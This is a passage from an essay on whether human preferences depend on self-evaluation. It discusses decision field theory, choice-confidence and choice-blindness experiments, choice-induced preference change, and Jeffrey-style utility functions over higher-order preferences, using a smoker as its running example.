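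Gordon Worley, another writer on alignment, also regards valence as the best candidate for what underlies human values, but takes a more radical view of preferences. Worley holds that a process in the brain generates decisions and that preferences are statistical regularities in those decisions, whereas people usually think preferences produce them. Animals make decisions regardless of how much they know about themselves, so Worley thinks a theory of decisions should work without treating preferences as causes. People can still notice their own preferences and take them into account, as they would any other fact about the world.

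One commenter suggested that the decision process relates to values less as a cause relates to its effect than as the electric charges in a computer relate to the video game it is running. This seems better, since a regularity in the smoker's decisions doesn't happen after them. Worley's definition of higher-order preferences as probability distributions over preferences is less convincing, because it leaves out the smoker's attitude to her craving, which Byrnes's account includes. A smoker whose preferences vary from day to day has such a distribution whether or not she wants any of them to change.

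Ordinary valuation might also produce the broad values that Ruthenis and Ngo associate with self-examination. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) proposes that people infer which general goal would bring them the most basic rewards, such as food or admiration, across the situations they expect to face. In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury. On the battlefield, the probability of reward is 0.9 for charging the enemy and 0.2 for fleeing. At the palace, it is 0.6 for drinking and 0.4 for rallying the nobles for war. Alexander combines such estimates with how likely each situation is and how attractive each goal seemed beforehand, and arrives at probabilities of 0.7 for conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury.

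In Rigoli's model, Alexander compares possible goals for his life and then pursues conquest for its own sake, even at the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. He never has to inspect or approve of the desires he already has. The model is theoretical and uses invented numbers, so it shows only that lasting values could arise in this way.

### A working model of deliberation

Decision field theory, which Sotala recommended as more realistic than a utility function, shows how a person could deliberate without evaluating herself. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, describe how the strength of a preference changes from one moment to the next:

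P(t + h) = S P(t) + V(t + h), where V(t) = C M W(t).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the time since deliberation began, and h is a small step of time.
- P(t) lists how strongly the person favours each option at time t.
- S determines how much of P(t) carries over to the next moment. Its off-diagonal entries let the options compete with each other.
- M holds the value of each option on each attribute, such as relief or health.
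- W(t) holds the weight of each attribute at time t. The weights fluctuate as attention shifts.
- C compares the options. With two options, it subtracts the weighted value of each from that of the other.
- V(t) is the result of this comparison. Busemeyer and Diederich call it valence, but it measures an option's momentary advantage over its rivals, whereas Byrnes's valence belongs to a whole thought.

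The person chooses the first option whose strength reaches a threshold, θ.

Suppose the smoker is choosing between a cigarette and nicotine gum. The cigarette scores 4 for relief and 1 for health, and the gum scores 2 for relief and 4 for health. When she attends only to relief, the cigarette has an advantage of 4 − 2 = 2. When she attends only to health, it has a disadvantage of 1 − 4 = −3. Let 90% of each strength carry over at every step, with no further competition between the options, and let both strengths start at zero. If she thinks about relief once and then about health twice, her preferences develop as follows:

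| Step | Attention | Strength for cigarette | Strength for gum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relief | 0.9 × 0 + 2 = 2 | −2 |
| 2 | Health | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | Health | 0.9 × (−1.2) − 3 = −4.08 | 4.08 |

She takes the cigarette at step 1 with a threshold of 1.5 and the gum at step 3 with a threshold of 4. Her values and the order of her thoughts are the same both times.

Researchers have observed such reversals in people under time pressure. They tend to occur when the most important attribute weakly favours one option and a less important attribute strongly favours the other. Busemeyer and Diederich explain them by supposing that attention starts with the most important attribute, so a hurried person decides before attending to the rest. The same assumption explains why people usually take less time to choose the more popular of two options.

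The model could include the smoker's opinion of herself as a third attribute, "what this choice would make me", on which the cigarette would score low, without changing the equation. Self-evaluation would then be one of the things she thinks about, as it is in Byrnes's account, and the model would need no separate process to apply it.

The theory answers van Gelder's complaint that utility theory gives no serious account of deliberation, but it still takes the person's values as given. Researchers have to supply M and the average attention weights, just as they would for a standard utility model, and neither model explains why the smoker gives relief a 4. *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) shows that the classic model, which adds up an option's weighted values, is a special case of the theory.

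A good fit to people's choices also doesn't prove that they deliberate in these steps. Hancock reports only a weak correlation between the number of steps the fitted model estimates and people's response times. The model's time parameter seems to work much like the scale parameter of a standard choice model, which reflects how consistently people pick the option with the higher estimated value. Hancock therefore advises interpreting such models' output cautiously.

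### What sets the threshold

According to Busemeyer and Diederich, people have a high threshold for important decisions and a low one for trivial or hurried decisions, and impulsive people decide faster than deliberative ones. Their model doesn't explain how a person sets the threshold. A controller might still be needed for that, and this matters because the threshold affects what people choose as well as how long they take.

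In one of Busemeyer and Diederich's calculations, raising the threshold θ from 1 to 2.5 increases the probability of choosing A over C from 58% to 69% and makes the decision take about six times as long. When they add option B, which is nearly identical to A, C is the most likely choice at the lower threshold (40%, against 31% for A), but A is the most likely at the higher one (37%, against 29% for C). An observer who wanted to know which option this person prefers would get a different answer depending on θ.

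Some thresholds can be set without a controller. A person's temperament could set the usual level, much as a thermostat has a setting without representing anything about the house. Experience could adjust that level, so that a smoker who has often regretted hasty decisions slows down when she sees a pack. In other cases, a shop's closing time ends the deliberation, and she takes whichever option is ahead. Byrnes would add that "I should think carefully about this" is itself a thought with a valence, so it can outweigh the thought of lighting up.

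Unfamiliar decisions are harder to explain without a controller. The smoker may have to judge how much is at stake and whether further thought is helping. If a separate process tracked the progress of her deliberation and adjusted the threshold accordingly, she would have a metacognitive architecture. Measuring confidence and effort can help show whether people have such a process.

Even then, it might control only how long she thinks, without judging which desires she should have. Willpower might not judge her desires either. In *the will*, Carruthers describes signals from the prefrontal cortex that suppress competing stimuli, memories and movements, which makes it easier to pursue a goal despite temptation. But signals that protect whatever goal is current could help the smoker stay on the sofa or help her keep looking for an open shop at midnight.

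### New values or discoveries about old ones

If one process assigns valence and learning keeps changing it, a person who changes her mind could be acquiring a new value or finding out what she valued all along. Byrnes and a commenter discussed this using the example of a child who loves eating lots of sweets until it makes them sick. Byrnes thought the sickness changes the valence of eating lots of sweets, so the child now wants something different. Byrnes took the commenter to think that the child had misunderstood their own preferences and then corrected the mistake. The commenter preferred to call the earlier preference "ill-considered" and saw this as adding to Byrnes's mechanism, not replacing it.

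The commenter also argued that people resist changes to their values mainly when they distrust the process behind them. Byrnes's own attitudes fit this fairly well. Byrnes has heard that occasional tobacco helps with concentration but is terrified of becoming addicted. Yet Byrnes is happy for marriage and parenthood to bring new preferences.

When a child gets sick from eating too many sweets and stops wanting them, their utility function may have changed, or only their beliefs. Suppose the child always hated nausea but didn't know that too many sweets cause it. Then one function over tastes and stomach aches describes the child before and after, and only the probabilities have changed. But nausea can also make a taste repulsive hours after the meal. If the sweets themselves now disgust the child, a function over those same outcomes has to change. A parent could tell the difference by offering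 a medicine that the child trusts to prevent nausea. If the child then asks for sweets again, the sickness mostly changed their beliefs.

Byrnes suspects that experience affects valence much more strongly than hearsay does. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is sure that it would produce intense feelings, but finds imagining it mostly neutral. People become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. A warning about stomach aches might therefore have changed what the child believed without making the sweets much less appealing.

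John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI alignment, defend a version of the discovery view. They argue that people treat reward as evidence about their values and update their beliefs about those values much as they update other beliefs. In their example, a diner tastes escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. The diner then learns what it is, feels disgusted and lowers their estimate of how good it is. Hearing that the dish is healthy raises the estimate again, without any new reward. Finally, the diner reflects that people have a built-in aversion to eating insects, which would produce disgust whatever their values were, and so gives the disgust less weight.

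This last step is an instance of "explaining away". When either of two causes could have produced an effect, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Suppose the smoker initially thinks there is a 30% probability that she truly values smoking and a 50% probability that she is dependent on nicotine. For simplicity, assume that the two are independent, that either would guarantee that she enjoys a cigarette, and that she wouldn't enjoy it otherwise. The probability of enjoyment is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. When she enjoys a cigarette, the probability that she values smoking rises to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 46%. If she then learns that she is dependent, it falls back to 30%, because dependence is enough to explain the enjoyment.

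The calculation assumes that there is a fact about what she truly values. One critic of Wentworth and Lorell denied this, arguing that someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing rather than about their true values. The critic added that wine maturing in a barrel is not becoming what it always was. Another commenter observed that people also say they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, which describes a change without implying an earlier mistake.

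Wentworth replied that their main claim is that people model themselves as having values to discover, whether or not such values exist. He compared values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but viewers can still learn about it and predict what it will look like next. If half the screen turns blue, they assume the television has failed. A commenter objected that without a real apple, nothing determines whether the television failed or the apple turned blue. Similarly, two people could agree on every pleasure the smoker has felt and still disagree about whether nicotine distorted her values or revealed them. Wentworth accepted that the evidence may never resolve some uncertainty of this kind.

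That concession weakens the discovery view as a general account. The view works well for the child who didn't know about nausea, because the child already disliked nausea before the discovery, but less well for the smoker, who may have had no settled attitude to smoking before she began to reflect on it. Still, Wentworth and Lorell show how someone could form and revise beliefs about her own values with the same reasoning she uses for everything else. This is a form of metacognition that doesn't require a metacognitive architecture.

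### How to tell one process from two

Both views predict that the smoker will sometimes dislike her craving and resist it. On both views, the people she admires can also influence what she disapproves of, since a separate evaluator could take its standards from them. Experiments to distinguish the views would have to look for cases in which her evaluation of cigarettes changes but her evaluation of cravings doesn't, or the reverse.

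The strongest evidence against a single valuation process would be a group of people who rank foods and drinks as consistently as anyone, and who can accurately describe their cravings and predict what they will do about them, but who can no longer say which cravings they would rather be without. Brain injury or a demanding mental task might produce this condition. The descriptions would have to be accurate because Byrnes also expects people to lose their higher-order preferences if they lose their model of themselves. If that model were intact and only the ability to evaluate desires had failed, it would be hard to argue that people use the same process to value drinks and desires, especially if other people showed the opposite pattern.

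Another test would be to repeatedly pair the thought of having a harmless craving with something pleasant, without giving people any reason to think better of the craving. If valence works as Byrnes proposes, people should come to disapprove of the craving less, just as they would come to like a neutral picture paired with the same pleasant thing. If they came to like the picture but their opinion of the craving stayed the same, despite equal attention to both, that would be evidence for a separate evaluator that responds to reasons.

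## Experiments on confidence, reflection and changes of preference

Much of the laboratory evidence on self-monitoring concerns people's confidence in their choices, which is simpler than a smoker's opinion of her craving. Researchers ask people to choose between two things and then say how sure they are that they chose the one they like better. Confidence is a judgement about one's own thinking, so it counts as metacognition, even though someone can be unsure about a choice without disapproving of any desire. Researchers can measure confidence separately from what people like.

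### Confidence in choices between snacks

*Confidence in value-based choice* (De Martino, Fleming and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 28 volunteers who had fasted for four hours. Each volunteer lay in a brain scanner and chose between snacks in about 170 pairs, seeing each pair twice. After every choice, they moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was right for them. Afterwards they bid up to £3 for each snack in an auction designed to reward honest bids. The difference between two bids measured how much more a volunteer valued one snack than the other.

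The size of this gap explained an average of just 17.7% of the variance in confidence, so confidence did not reflect the gap alone. When volunteers were confident, they more reliably picked the snack they had bid more for. When a pair came round again, they reversed 14.7% of their choices. On a scale up to 500, their initial confidence averaged 211 for choices they later reversed and 340 for choices they repeated. Confidence predicted reversals even after the researchers allowed for the gap between the bids. An economist who fitted a utility function to the bids would have to treat the reversals as random error, but the volunteers had some idea which choices they might reverse.

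De Martino and colleagues explain this with a race model, a relative of decision field theory in which evidence for each option builds up in a separate total. Confidence is the distance between the totals when one of them reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a smoker's total for a cigarette reaches it when her total for nicotine gum is 3. The distance is 7, and she feels sure. On another evening, her total for gum is 9 when her total for the cigarette reaches 10, so the distance is 1 and she feels less sure. She values both options the same on both evenings and takes the cigarette each time, but she comes much closer to choosing the gum on the second evening.

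In this model, comparing the options also produces confidence, without a second valuation. Some part of her brain must still read the distance for her to report it, and the scans suggested where this might happen. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing options, rose with both confidence and the gap in value. Activity in part of the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex tracked confidence but not the gap in value. The two areas were also more strongly coupled in volunteers whose confidence better predicted their accuracy.

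This is some evidence for the representing half of a metacognitive architecture, but not for the regulating half, since reading out confidence doesn't regulate anything. The interpretation is also open to dispute, because De Martino and colleagues allow that the brain may compute confidence elsewhere and pass it to the valuation area. Their results come from only 20 people, after they excluded three who chose erratically and one who used too little of the confidence scale. The exclusions made sense for fitting the model, but they may have removed the people with the weakest self-monitoring.

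Low confidence could also precede reversals without causing them, since a close race between the options would produce both. To test whether it causes them, researchers have to change confidence and nothing else. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes an attempt to do this with perceptual judgements. The researchers altered the stimuli so that 28 people became slightly more confident but no more accurate. People whose confidence rose more changed their minds less (r = −0.69). But the researchers didn't assign the size of each person's rise, so some other difference between people could explain the correlation. Perceptual judgements also have right answers, which a preference for gum over cigarettes may lack.

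Smoking is partly a conflict between a reward now and a reward later, which many people regard as a test of self-control. Bulley (2022) examined confidence in choices of this kind. People were not more confident when they chose to wait, as they might have been if waiting meant that a wiser part of the mind had prevailed. They were more confident when the rewards were larger, closer to the present and further apart in subjective value. Low confidence again went with more changes of mind, and it also made people easier to nudge towards patience. Resisting temptation thus looked much like any other comparison of values, as Byrnes's account would predict.

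### Deciding how much to think

Decision field theory leaves open how people set their threshold for deciding. Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, propose that people weigh the effort of thinking against the confidence they expect to gain from it. Their model works as follows:

1. A person starts with a quick estimate of each option's value and some uncertainty about it, expressed as a variance, σ₀.
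2. Her confidence is the probability that the option she currently favours really is the better one for her.
3. An amount of thought z reduces each variance to 1 / (1/σ₀ + βz). It also shifts each estimate by a random amount with mean 0 and variance γz, because she can't know in advance what she will think of.
4. She chooses the z that maximises R × P(z) − αz, where P(z) is the confidence she expects to reach, R is the importance of the decision and α is the cost of each unit of thought.

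Suppose the smoker's first estimates are 6 for a cigarette and 5 for gum, each with a variance of 2. The difference is 1, with a standard deviation of 2, so she is 69% confident that she would like the cigarette more. Suppose a few minutes' thought would cut each variance to 0.5 and shift each estimate by a random amount with a variance of 0.5. The gum would then have a 16% chance of overtaking the cigarette, and she could expect to finish about 82% confident in whichever option she then favours. If R is 10, the extra confidence is worth 10 × (0.82 − 0.69) = 1.3, and the thinking is worthwhile if that outweighs the time and effort.

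Lee and Daunizeau tested the model on 41 people, who rated pictures of 148 foods, chose one food from each of 74 pairs and then rated all the foods again. To measure certainty separately from value, they asked people to mark on a slider how much they liked each food, then widen a bar around the mark to cover every rating that felt compatible with their liking. After each choice, people also rated their confidence and how much they had thought about it.

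People took longer when two foods had similar ratings and when they were less certain of those ratings. They also took longer over seven choices when they knew they would have to eat the food, and less time over seven others when each second cost them €0.20. In 14.5% of cases they chose against their first ratings but in line with their second ones, which Lee and Daunizeau count as a change of mind. The model, fitted only to response times and reported effort, predicted confidence and changes of mind better than chance. But it captured only about 81% of the variability that simple regressions on the ratings could capture, and contrary to its prediction, people's gains in certainty did not depend on how similar the foods were.

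*The online metacognitive control of decisions* (Bénon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls such control metacognitive because a person weighs confidence, as the benefit, against effort. This kind of metacognition controls effort, whereas a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes is exercising another kind, which evaluates desires. The model leaves out the second kind, since its controller treats shifts in value as random and no direction as better than another. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which desires they have, could use this kind of control to work out which desire to satisfy.

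Controlling effort can still change what a person prefers. If the smoker does not think about the choice, she cannot discover that she would rather have the gum. A person's view of her own desires might also affect how important a decision seems to her, and so how long she thinks about it. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that importance could depend on a person's larger goals, as in moral decisions, but they do not explain what determines it.

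### Defending choices they did not make

People often explain their preferences by describing a process of self-examination. The smoker might say she quit because she disliked what the habit had made of her. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, gave a reason to be wary of such explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

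People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed the swap no more often when the faces were less alike, but somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose. They explained the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. In later work described in *Choice Blindness* (2006), supermarket shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then tasted their supposed favourite again. They detected no more than a third of the swaps.

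Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) challenge earlier findings in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They suspected that people often notice a swap but don't report it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Eight of the 30 trials contained a swap. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 84% of the swaps and wrongly picked out only about 3% of the other trials. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not reported. In a second experiment, with 23 people and pictures of faces, the researchers again found that people had noticed swaps without reporting them.

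Swaps were probably easier to notice in the first experiment than in the original, because there were more of them and each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before people had to explain their choice. The experiment also asked people to guess which photograph had scored higher in a competition, rather than which one they preferred. But even with the first swap, more people identified it later (31) than reported it at the time (10). Failing to report a swap is therefore poor evidence that people have lost track of what they wanted.

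Grassi and colleagues' results suggest that people know their own choices better than earlier work implied, but not that their explanations are more reliable. Ten people in the first experiment reported no swaps. Eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't picked, and nine said they had assumed the false outcomes were part of the experiment. Whether people are deceived or just cooperating, they can give plausible reasons for a choice that those reasons did not cause. The smoker's story about why she quit may be true, but a psychologist would need other evidence that self-examination led her to quit.

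### Whether choosing changes what people like

People may also come to like something because they chose it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested this with the free-choice paradigm, in which participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, a pattern called the spreading of alternatives. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's behaviour and preferences conflict. If that is right, people adjust their preferences because they monitor themselves.

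Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the ratings would spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so a person may not equally like two items she rates the same, and her choice shows which one she prefers. Suppose the smoker really likes fruit gum at 8 and mint gum at 6, but rates both at 7. She will probably choose the fruit gum, and her next ratings will tend to be closer to 8 and 6.

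| | Real liking throughout | First rating | Expected second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit gum (chosen) | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Mint gum (rejected) | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The chosen gum has gained 1 point and the rejected gum has lost 1, for a spread of 2, although she likes both as much as before. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments with fixed preferences and obtained the same pattern that dissonance theory predicts, including a larger spread after difficult choices than after easy ones.

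Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, but recovered the result in a restricted form. *When Flexibility Is Stable* also describes a reply that the problem shrinks as choices between similar items become more random. These replies limit the objection but don't remove it, because experimenters have found the spurious spread in real people. When some participants rated the items twice before choosing, their ratings still spread in the direction of the later choice, even though that choice couldn't have affected them.

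Researchers can use this order as a control and test whether the ratings spread further when the choice comes between the two ratings. Chen and Risen found no difference in their first study and a marginal one (p = 0.06) when they made the choices more meaningful. Izuma and colleagues found a larger spread with the choice in between, and a matching change in the ventral striatum, an area that responds to reward. Sharot and colleagues instead made sure that the choice could not reveal existing preferences. They told people that two holiday destinations would flash up for two milliseconds, showed them nonsense strings instead, and asked them to choose. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to destinations that a computer had picked for them.

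Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier analysis of 18 conventional studies had found an average of 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a later meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman of designs free of the artefact, also supports a real effect. So choosing seems to change preferences, but probably by less than half as much as psychologists had thought.

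It is less clear that self-monitoring produces the change. Lee and Daunizeau found a spread in their own data and attribute it to people re-evaluating the foods before they choose. They point out that they could predict the spread from effort alone, and that they had previously found it to be more strongly related to the initial ratings than in a control where people chose last. Re-evaluation can't explain the blind choices, since the nonsense strings gave people nothing to evaluate. There, the belief that they had made the choice must have influenced them. That belief is about themselves, but only about what they did. People could infer that they like a place from having picked it, without inspecting their desires, as they might infer a friend's tastes from what the friend orders.

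### Infants, monkeys and patients

Experiments on infants, animals and patients can reveal more than experiments on healthy adults about whether preferences form without self-monitoring. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* describes seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. Infants who chose one of two options then liked the other less, as adults do. Verbal reasoning could not have caused this change, but the infants might still have had a wordless sense of how sure they were. The result is therefore stronger evidence that preferences can change without reflection than that they can change without any metacognition.

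Egan and colleagues reported similar effects in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. After Chen and Risen raised their objection, Egan's team repeated the work with choices that could not reveal a preference. Izuma and Murayama agree that this solved the original problem but find others. Egan's team measured the children's new preferences with a second blind choice, which can't reflect what a child likes. They measured the monkeys' preferences with ten further choices, and if choosing changes preferences, those choices could have changed them again.

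Lieberman and colleagues found that patients with amnesia showed the spreading of alternatives although they had trouble remembering what they had chosen. This looked like preference change without conscious self-monitoring, but the patients' ratings may have spread for purely statistical reasons, because ratings also spread in people who have not chosen yet.

None of this work tests patients who have lost the ability to judge their own confidence but can still choose between foods. De Martino and colleagues simulated something similar by adding noise to the process that reads out confidence. The simulated person's confidence became a worse guide to their choices, but the choices were just as accurate. If real patients resembled the simulation, they would have ordinary preferences and little insight into them. Such patients would be hard to identify with existing tests. *Computational characterization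 of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* points out that researchers have almost always measured metacognitive ability with tasks that have correct answers, such as trivia questions. A patient who can't tell when she has misremembered a word might still know when she is unsure which soup she wants.

### Where people locate the true self

Someone who thinks that real preferences consist partly in self-evaluation could reply that choices between snacks are beside the point. Frankfurt was interested in which desires are truly a person's own, and many readers share his feeling that an unwilling addict's craving is not. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues from research in experimental philosophy that this feeling has another source. He compares three cases about a woman called Sandra:

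- Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. People tend to say that the craving is not part of her true self.
- Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because her friends all use it. People tend to say that the aversion is part of her true self, even though she rejects it.
- Sandra is drawn to one university subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should study another. Here people have no view about which desire is better, and they tend to see the unreflective one as more truly hers.

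Knobe concludes that people assign to a person's true self whatever they think draws that person towards the good. Cases like the first are probably more common than cases like the second, which could be why philosophers came to associate the true self with second-order desires. His essay gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong these tendencies are or how many people depart from them.

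The findings concern how observers see Sandra. They don't establish what her preferences consist of or how she formed them, so Frankfurt could hold that the observers are wrong. But they do weaken the support his theory gets from the unwilling addict, because people would react the same way if they just thought heroin was bad. They also suggest that a doctor who is asked which of the smoker's desires is really hers may name the one that is better for her, and sincerely believe that this is a fact about the patient.

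### Which reading of "requires" fits

These experiments do not support the constitutive reading, on which preferences consist partly in self-evaluation. The researchers measured what people liked by their bids, ratings and choices, and found preferences orderly enough to predict behaviour without asking anyone to evaluate their own desires. If the constitutive reading covers only preferences that people endorse, it is true by definition, so no experiment could count for or against it.

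The infant experiments make the developmental reading unlikely for simple likes and dislikes, which people seem to acquire without self-evaluation. The question is still open for preferences that infants don't have, like wanting to be a non-smoker.

The experiments best support the causal reading, but mainly for metacognition that controls effort. People think longer when they are unsure, and when they think longer they are more likely to change their minds. Even this evidence is mostly correlational, since difficult choices could cause the doubt, the long deliberation and the reversals. Showing that evaluating a desire changes it would require a different sort of experiment. Researchers could randomly assign smokers to two groups and ask one to spend half an hour considering whether they want to be people who crave cigarettes, and the other to spend the same time on the costs and health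 effects of smoking. Both groups would think about cigarettes with similar effort. If the first group still ranked smoking lower than the second group did a month later, the difference would be hard to explain by the amount of thinking.

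## Ways to write deliberation into a utility function

A smoker's deliberation can enter a utility function in two ways. It can be an input (an argument) of the function, so that the function assigns numbers to her thoughts, among other things. It can also determine the numbers, as when someone defines her utility function as the one she would settle on after a month of careful reflection.

An AI assistant might treat her differently depending on which kind of function it maximised. Suppose a month of reflection would lead her to conclude that smoking is worth the risk. If the function were defined by what she would conclude after that month, the assistant would bring her cigarettes and would have no reason to make time for the reflection, unless she would also conclude that reflecting is valuable in itself. If the function instead gave high numbers to histories in which she reflects, the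 assistant would encourage her to reflect, whatever she concluded.

### Adding preferences to the outcomes

Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) includes a person's own preferences among the things she ranks. In his decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people rank propositions, which he treats as sets of possible worlds. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probability. People can rank propositions they have no control over, such as "it will be sunny tomorrow", so they can also rank propositions about their own desires. *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences* (Moutafakis 1987) describes the connective "Pref", which Jeffrey introduced for this purpose. "Pref" joins two propositions to make a third, so a person can rank "smoking Pref abstaining"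 above or below "abstaining Pref smoking".

Jeffrey's example, as Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, recounts it, was a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather have the opposite preference. The following utilities, which are invented for illustration, produce this pattern:

| | She prefers smoking | She prefers abstaining |
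|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 4 | 1 |
| She abstains | 2 | 6 |

Tonight she prefers smoking, so only the first column applies, and she smokes because 4 is more than 2. If someone offered her a pill that made her prefer abstaining, she would take it, because she would then abstain and get 6. If the pill works only with probability q and its side effects reduce her utility by c, taking it has an expected utility of 6q + 4(1 − q) − c, which is more than 4 whenever c is less than 2q. With a 50% chance of success, she would accept side effects that reduce her utility by up to 1.

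A utility function over acts alone can't represent a smoker who would take a pill that led her to abstain, because it would have to rank smoking above abstaining to explain why she smokes and below it to explain why she would take the pill. If the outcomes include her preference as well as her act, a single function can represent both choices.

The numbers have to agree with the column headings. If smoking while preferring to abstain were worth 7 instead of 1, the function would rank smoking above abstaining in a situation defined by her preference for abstaining. Her preference appears in both the domain and the numbers, and the mathematics of utility doesn't guarantee that the two will match. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong mentions that a utility function that refers to the agent's own preferences can be inconsistent.

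Jeffrey's way of calculating utility also has an odd consequence for someone who is unsure what she prefers. Suppose the smoker thinks there is a 70% chance that she prefers abstaining if she abstains tonight, but only a 10% chance if she smokes. The utility of abstaining is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, and the utility of smoking is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. According to the theory, she should abstain, partly because abstaining would be good news about her desires. But one evening's abstinence might do nothing to change those desires, and if she does prefer smoking, abstaining gives her a utility of 2 instead of 4. Critics of Jeffrey's decision theory have long objected that it can favor choices that are evidence of something good but don't cause it.

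All four numbers in the table are inputs, and none of them represents deliberation. The pill moves the smoker from one column to the other in a single step. The outcomes would represent her thinking only if they also included how she came to prefer abstaining. She might assign 6 to being a non-smoker who reasoned her way there, 5 to being one because of a pill, and 3 to being one because of an advertisement. She would then take the pill if she had no better option, would prefer to reason her way there if the effort lowered her utility by less than 1, and would avoid the advertisement even though it would leave her happy not to smoke.

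Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that utility functions can capture nearly any form of preference, including a person's wish for their preferences to depend on the order in which they encounter things. The function only has to be conditional on what the person sees and when. But somebody must then assign a number to every way the smoker might change her mind, including through arguments she has never heard.

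A reader of Armstrong's work raised a practical difficulty with this approach. When people judge whether someone is thinking well, they score a decision process, whereas a utility function usually scores states or histories of the world. To apply such a judgement, an AI would have to predict which thoughts a history contains, score them, and convert the score into utility, and it could make a mistake at each step.

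### How fast the table grows

Adding a second level of preference to the table makes it much larger, and a third makes it unmanageable. If the options are a cigarette, nicotine gum and nothing, a function over acts needs three numbers. There are six strict rankings of the three options, so a function over acts and rankings needs 3 × 6 = 18. There are 720 strict rankings of those six rankings, so one more level brings the total to 18 × 720 = 12,960. The table is larger still if people can be indifferent between two rankings, as *Metrizable preferences over preferences* (Laffond, Lainé and Sanver, 2020) allows. There are then 4,683 ways to order the six rankings, so the table needs 18 × 4,683 = 84,294 numbers. Adding a fourth option, such as a nicotine patch, gives 24 rankings and about 6 × 10²³ strict ways to rank them.

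Nobody could get these numbers by asking, so *Measuring Differences of Opinion* (Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho, 2025) proposes using a person's own ranking of the options to infer how she would rank all possible rankings of them. The simplest rule orders these rankings by the number of pairs of options on which they disagree with her own, fewest first. If the smoker's own order is "cigarette, gum, nothing", the rule would put "gum, cigarette, nothing" near the top of her list because it disagrees on one pair, and "nothing, gum, cigarette" at the bottom because it disagrees on all three.

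But the smoker who wants to quit would put "nothing, gum, cigarette" at the top. Nana Noumi and colleagues consider more flexible rules, which can give some disagreements more weight than others, but they assume throughout that people prefer a ranking that disagrees less with their own. Each person's current ranking therefore always comes first, which rules out anyone who would like to have different preferences. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose of modeling how people judge rankings that a manager or a government has chosen. The method could accommodate the smoker by measuring distance from the ranking she thinks ideal instead of the one she has, but someone would then have to supply the ideal ranking, which is what she is deliberating about.

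Ji does start from an ideal ranking and uses it to value acts of choosing. Choosing x from a menu A has the value

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v is a utility function for the ideal ranking and r(A) is an option on the menu that serves as the standard of comparison. Suppose the smoker's ideal values are 5 for nothing, 3 for gum and 0 for a cigarette, and she chooses gum when all three are available. If she compares herself with the worst she could have done, the choice is worth 3 − 0 = 3, and she feels something like pride. If she compares herself with the best, it is worth 3 − 5 = −2, which is more like guilt. A smoker of the second sort would do better with nothing but gum in the house, since taking the only option available is worth 0.

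If the menu never changes, r(A) is constant and only v affects how she ranks her choices. Ji concludes that an observer could not then distinguish a preference about preferences from an ordinary preference about options. Jeffrey's smoker always has the same two options, to smoke or to abstain, so nobody could discover her higher-order preference by counting her cigarettes. Paying for the pill or asking a friend to hide the pack would be better evidence. The formula also leaves out the craving she wants to lose. By "preferring a preference", Ji means preferring to behave as if one had it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but turns it down fully satisfies her higher-order preference.

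### Reading higher-order standards from a brain

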